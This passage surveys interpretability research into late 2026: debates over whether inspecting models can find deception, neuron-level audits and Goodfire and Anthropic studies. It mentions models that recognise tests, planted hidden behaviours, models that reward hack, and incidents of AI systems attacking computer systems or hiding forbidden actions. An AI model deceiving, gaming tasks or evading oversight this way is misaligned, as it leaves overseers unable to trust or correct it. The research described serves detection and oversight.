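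The 2027 goal is hard to check because nobody knows how many flaws a model has. An exercise with a planted flaw shows whether auditors can find that flaw, but not what share of the model's other flaws they would miss. Anthropic was also far from the goal when Amodei set it, since its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only a minority of prompts. Amodei still presented interpretability as one of the main defenses against misaligned models in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and pointed to its use in audits before release.

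Two replies in May 2025 disputed how much to expect from this research. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that complex systems resist explanation in terms of their smallest parts. They noted that meteorologists predict storms without tracking each molecule, and that a model with a trillion weights may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended studying patterns across a whole layer's activations instead. Their argument is stronger against Olah's hope of explaining all of a model's behavior than against partial explanations, since researchers have predicted mistakes in language models from circuits that covered only one task.

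Nanda, by then the leader of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had been among the more enthusiastic supporters of auditing in 2022, but he now thought that neither interpretability nor behavioral testing would give high confidence that a powerful model was safe. Dictionaries miss part of what a model represents, and failing to find deception does not prove there is none. But methods that fail in different ways can still catch more together than either does alone. If a behavioral test misses 20 percent of deceptive models and an internal probe misses 30 percent, the two together miss only 6 percent if their failures are independent. A model that could recognize both kinds of test might defeat both, so the real figure could be much higher.

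### The pragmatic and ambitious programs

In December 2025 the disagreement became a choice between two research programs. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind set out theirs in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had largely given up on reverse engineering whole models and proposed to work as follows:

1. Choose a concrete problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as models that behave differently when they recognize a test.
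2. Find a proxy task, which is a measurable task that researchers can do now and that should show progress on the real problem.
3. Try the simplest method first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and use a more complicated one only if it does better.

One example researchers have used as a guide is Anthropic's experiment on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered an important question without fully explaining how the model recognized a test.

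The best argument for the pragmatic program is the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, whose weaknesses became clear only when the team compared them with simple probes on a practical task. The program's weak point is its reliance on proxy tasks. Researchers can score a deception detector only on deception they have found or created themselves, and real deception by a capable model might look different internally. There would be good reason to doubt the program if methods that did well on proxy tasks repeatedly failed on problems that researchers discovered later by other means.

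Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that full understanding was still worth pursuing and that the field was finding simpler and more faithful circuits. He compared this to using a debugger to follow what a program does, rather than adding print statements and guessing at the cause of an error. Following the mechanism matters most when two explanations predict the same behavior, as when a model may be honest or only pretending to be.

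Gao also argued that ambitious research can measure its progress. Researchers can score it by how small a circuit can be and still do the task, as his team did with weight-sparse models. This is better than judging features by how readable they seem. But the score applies to one task at a time, and Gao's team found its circuits on simple tasks in small, inefficient models.

Greenblatt's standard suggests that the ambitious program would be in doubt if researchers could still explain only a small share of a randomly chosen part of a model, or if that share fell as models grew. Finding more clean circuits would then show only that some parts of a model are easy to understand. If the share rose, Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection would be much weaker. The programs can also help each other, since a probe that works gives ambitious researchers something specific to explain, and an explanation of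 why it works could let pragmatic researchers predict when it will fail.

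## The return to neurons in late 2026

By 2023 most of the field had ruled out neurons as the units for explaining a network. That year, Anthropic wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

A minority of researchers kept studying neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven models and concluded that early layers spread features over combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one high-level property of the text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. Its method can find such neurons from the model's weights and one sample text, even if the neurons are inactive on that text.

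Arora and colleagues then traced whole circuits of MLP neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found small sets of neurons that each handled one step, such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Anthropic had trained a transcoder with millions of features to trace such steps, but Arora and colleagues did it without training a second model. Transluce hosts their code.

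### Cats, cars and V shapes

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped produce. He called the essay informal and its argument a working hypothesis.

His best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which he and his colleagues had presented in 2020 as an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars. When he looked at the images again, he noticed that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both V-shaped. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does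 not respond to a dobermann's face.

Finding a theme in a few images is weak evidence, since Szegedy's group had found themes for random directions the same way in 2013. The pool table and the dobermann are better evidence, because the V-shape description could have failed on them. If the description is right, a researcher who sees a positive weight from 4e:55 no longer has to wonder whether the later neuron detects cats or cars. But the images from 2020 had also shown furry legs, which a V shape does not obviously cover. In a revision on October 30, Cammarata clarified that 4e:55 does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

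Cammarata also withdrew the other famous example from *Zoom In*, the car feature that seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that later neurons reconstructed the car feature from those dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting new inputs during training that are related to the ones it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself". Each new input is related to the one before it, but "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Cammarata traces the idea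 to the 2021 paper on CLIP's neurons, which he wrote before he had watched neurons change over training.

In a network that is short of neurons, superposition predicts that unrelated features will share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalization predicts that related features will share one.

Cammarata tested this by retraining InceptionV1 with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, while keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars, but he did not see any neuron respond to unrelated things.

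This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because Cammarata changed the suspected cause and the incoherent neurons disappeared. But it comes from one image classifier, and a language model has to represent far more. Even in InceptionV1, Gorton had used sparse autoencoders to find curve orientations in the early layers that no known curve neuron covered.

### Why 1.7 percent did not become 90 percent

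For language models, Cammarata relied on audits of neurons. He estimated that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling was about four percentage points. He also audited Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

Unlike neurons in GPT-2, each neuron in models like Qwen computes two weighted sums, passes one of them, the gate, through a smooth version of the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. If the gate's sum is 3, the smooth ReLU gives about 2.9, so a second sum of 2 produces an activation of about 5.7 and a second sum of −2 produces about −5.7. The neuron can therefore be strongly active in two opposite ways, which Cammarata calls its poles. He estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job and 7 percent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2 to 4 percent.

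| Estimate | Units | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's description predicts the activations, by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026, GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026, Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

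Going from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like improvement, as thezvi pointed out in *I Can See Everything*. Both GPT-2 XL figures describe the same network, so the difference between them comes from better tools and a different test. In 2023, a description had to predict how strongly a neuron responded to each token. In 2026, a neuron could have related offshoots and still pass. The Qwen figure also comes from a newer model and counts each pole of a neuron separately, so a neuron with a different function at each pole could count as two successes.

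Cammarata acknowledged that the percentages depend on where an auditor sets the thresholds, especially for weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated only because the auditing tool used the text before each token and not the next word, which was "boat". He included a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

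### Sorting a neuron's uses by circuit

On November 10, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in these blocks each time the model ran, which raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. These results support Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, although a small average increase in loss can hide serious damage on a few kinds of text.

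The team then traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron's activation and which later neurons it affected, instead of asking whether the activating texts looked alike. They called these connections the neuron's subcircuit and clustered the subcircuits into modes. Two texts on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same causal role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for almost all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

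The number of modes depends partly on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one. The study therefore includes random-direction baselines, the type of control that Bau's group used on image networks in 2017. If random directions had equally few modes, the low count would be a result of the method, not a property of neurons.

AI agents also ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

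- **Detection.** A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was 95 percent accurate when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the team used these predictions in place of the real values. This recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. If ablation did 10 units of damage and the best possible simulation could repair 8, these simulations would repair about 5.8.
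- **Writing.** A model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the detection test easy, since few random passages are related to Colorado. Passages about neighboring states would make it harder. The simulation test is more demanding and, unlike OpenAI's 2023 scores, it measures an effect on the model's output. Tigges and colleagues were more cautious than the essay's title suggests. They wrote that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claimed only that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that a short description can capture.

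### What neurons add to the residual stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship program, focused on what a neuron writes to the residual stream. A neuron always writes its activation multiplied by the same list of output weights. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these lists with the J-lens, Anthropic's method for finding what an activation disposes a model to say.

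One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on prompts about two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the answer "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates does not include the name.

Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three objections to neurons:

| Objection | Their finding |
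|---|---|
| A neuron responds to unrelated inputs | It contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases |
| Representations change from layer to layer | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to most other layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts |

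The first finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron can contribute one concept at a time but different concepts in different contexts. The third finding is consistent with Google DeepMind's failure in 2023 to find an interpretable algorithm for recalling which sport an athlete plays. The lookup may follow no simple rule even if people can interpret the neurons involved.

### Trying neurons on safety problems

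*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether readable neurons were useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than such classifiers. Unlike sparse autoencoders, neurons don't require training a dictionary first, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

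A separate project, the *Neuron Persona Library*, raised and then lowered the activation of each of a model's 442,368 neurons, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4 percent of replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. As with Golden Gate Claude, this shows what a neuron can do when its activation is artificially changed, not what it normally does.

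Shone and Dunlap also compared models before and after further training. They used models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviors, and the neurons that changed helped an auditor find these behaviors.

Their most striking result concerned unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they examined 23 public models that developers had trained to forget facts useful for cyberattacks. On a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy had fallen toward chance. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

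The methods with the best test scores left certain neurons 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity. The extra activity disrupted how the models calculated answers without removing the knowledge. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered the lost answers, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing. The study did not test whether the models could help someone carry out an attack.

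### Objections and replies

Some of the loudest praise for Cammarata's essay came from OpenAI. Dean Ball said that its publication might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. He was more cautious in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he wrote that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the finding but wrong about what it means. OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire only months earlier, so its employees' enthusiasm is weaker evidence than a competitor's would be. thezvi quoted an observer who noticed that the people celebrating did not work on interpretability, while researchers who did, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was merely fine.

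Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought Cammarata had defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic.

Cammarata answers that the exact definition matters little compared with why meanings share a neuron. This answer is incomplete. People can connect almost any two things through enough intermediate steps, so recursive generalization needs a limit on what counts as related. One possible test is to follow a neuron through training and check whether its meanings appear in the order the explanation requires, such as "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata says this pattern has held wherever he has looked. The modes in Goodfire's companion study also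 help, because they depend on what a neuron does and not on whether a person can think of a connection.

Nanda's other objection was that understanding some of what each neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. He gave the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Researchers would have to explain how neurons combine, which labels for single neurons do not do. Cammarata, by contrast, argues that each explanation limits the possible explanations of connected neurons, so understanding a whole network may be easier than finding "deception" in an unexplained one. He called the hope that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

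Neurons are also only one part of a transformer. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLPs were already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expected researchers to need different tools for the residual stream and attention heads.

Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, warned that the essay had not been peer reviewed. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the claim. It sells Silico, which includes a research agent for $1,000 a month, and Cammarata recommends studying neurons with many agent-run experiments. But the company does not depend on neurons alone. In September, its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) had described trained probes for catching models that cheat on their tasks.

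Anthropic's interpretability team, meanwhile, moved away from explaining whole networks. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favored research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which made their written reasoning a less reliable guide to how they think. Another was a series of incidents in which AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behavior.
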